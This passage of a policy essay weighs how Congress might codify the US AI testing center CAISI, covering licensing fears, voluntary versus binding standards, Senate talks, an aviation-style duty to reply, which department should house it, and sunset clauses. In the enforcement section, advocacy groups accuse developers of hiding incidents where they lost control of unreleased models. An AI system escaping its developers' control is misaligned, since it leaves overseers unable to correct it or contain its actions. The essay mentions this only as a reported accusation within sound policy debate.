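Investors and founders worry instead that a permanent testing body is a step towards a government that decides which models may go on sale. Large developers could pay for lawyers and withstand the delay, but start-ups might not be able to. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. The month before, ABC News reports, Trump had asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

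Federal drug regulation is a precedent for that kind of growth. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, the federal government could prosecute companies for mislabelled medicines but could not stop a new one from going on sale. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects around the world, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

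But Congress gave regulators those powers mainly because of the disasters, not because a small food and drug office already existed. Blocking the 1906 act would hardly have made legislators less concerned about poisoned medicine. The CAISI bill also denies the director any power to regulate, and Congress would have to pass another act to change that.

The stronger reply is that the United States blocked two models in June 2026 without any licensing law. Сизов reports that the Commerce Department used export controls and lifted them at the end of the month, when Secretary Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. A company that fears arbitrary decisions about its products should worry about such controls at least as much as about a testing body with published methods. Still, opponents of licensing are right that some legislators want to go much further than testing.

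### Enforcement or voluntary standards

ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued for enforcement in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also accused developers of not being fully open about incidents where they lost control of unreleased models.

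Their letter points to the most awkward objection to codifying CAISI in its present form. A developer chooses which models the center sees and for how long, but can still tell customers that government experts have examined its product. Making that arrangement permanent might lend companies credibility and give Congress an excuse to do nothing more. The worry is reasonable, but a mandatory public summary would reduce it. A company would find it hard to promote a four-day test, for example, if the center had publicly reported that four days was too short.

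The groups that want enforcement, however, seem to regard a statute for CAISI as something to build on, even if the center's work stays voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI both signed the September letter, and both had praised the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act in February, although that bill would keep the work voluntary.

Several senators were negotiating stronger AI rules in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan to let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan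 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, then published her own framework of six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She had cosponsored the voluntary bill in February. The title of Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) indicates that in October she was looking for a federal role in testing.

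Others want CAISI to remain a standards body. The Software & Information Industry Association praises NIST's influence abroad and wants CAISI to write guidance and benchmarks as well as assess national security risks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, supports voluntary standards and safety measures. Their best argument is that companies talk more freely to scientists who cannot punish them. Voluntary standards can also become mandatory later. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and in 2017 Trump ordered every federal agency to use it.

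Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Although the authority is an industry body, nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it.

#### A tester that others must answer

American aviation offers a way to separate testing from enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can make rules or fine an airline. Congress took the board out of the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticize the department freely. The board has to publish its reports, and the Transportation Secretary has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days. By the board's count, recipients have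 adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations.

A similar duty to reply would suit CAISI. If the center found a serious flaw in a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to state in writing, within perhaps 30 days, what the department would do about it. The center would gain influence but no power over companies. Had this duty existed in June 2026, the Secretary would have had to explain how the export controls related to the center's tests.

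The comparison is limited because airliner crashes are public and the board can legally demand the evidence, whereas a developer can keep a near-disaster secret and CAISI could not make it hand over the logs. A duty to reply would therefore help only with flaws the center managed to find, and Congress would still have to decide whether to require developers to report incidents and submit models.

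### Which department should house CAISI?

The Commerce Department says its mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth". Two people familiar with the House committee's discussions told Transformer that some members saw a possible conflict between that mission and safety. Those members had considered the Energy, Defense and State Departments instead.

The Department of Energy has the best case for housing CAISI. Its laboratories already handle nuclear secrets, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ biologists and chemists whom CAISI would otherwise have to borrow. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory evaluation programme at the department. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were still pressing for a vote on an AI bill a year later. But the department has its own stake in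 the industry, because it builds supercomputers with chip companies and leases land for private data centres. Moving CAISI there would replace one conflict of interest with another.

The Defense Department has money and expertise, and Congress passes a bill on its programmes every year. But it also buys AI for military use, and foreign institutes might hesitate to share results with a tester housed there. The State Department has experience negotiating with other governments but has no laboratories. Neither department seems well suited to housing scientists who need to publish and win companies' trust.

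CAISI could also leave NIST but remain in Commerce, as the Great American AI Act draft proposes. Its director would then report to the Secretary without going through NIST. Findings might reach the Secretary sooner, but the center would lose the scientific managers who can now stand between it and political officials. The introduced version of H.R. 9363 only permits the Secretary to study such a move, and it limits the study to locations within Commerce, which excludes Energy, Defense and State.

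British experience suggests that the choice of department matters less than it seems. UK AISI gained its influence inside a department whose aims included growing the technology industry, and moving CAISI to another department would not give it the same political connections. A move would also take months, since staff would have to transfer and lawyers might have to rewrite the agreements with developers. Congress would probably achieve more by imposing a duty to publish, which would work in any department.

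### Giving the mandate an end date

A sunset clause is a compromise with people who fear that the mandate will become outdated or grow into licensing. The CAISI bill would expire after five years. By then legislators should know whether the center has found anything that developers missed, and they could rewrite duties that no longer made sense. But if they had lost interest, the mandate would lapse without a vote.

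A law can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that told the government about cyber threats, much as the CAISI bill would protect developers that share information about their models. The act had a ten-year limit. The administration and leading members of both parties wanted to renew it, but one committee chairman objected and the government was about to shut down. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily about six weeks later as part of a spending deal.

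A lapse would hurt CAISI more if it happened midway through testing an unreleased model, because the developer's lawyers might advise against sharing more information. Each renewal would also give AI companies a chance to bargain for weaker terms, as drug companies can when their fees come up for renewal. Congress could limit both problems by ordering an independent review in the fourth year and by keeping the confidentiality rules in force for information companies had already shared, even if the rest of the act lapsed.
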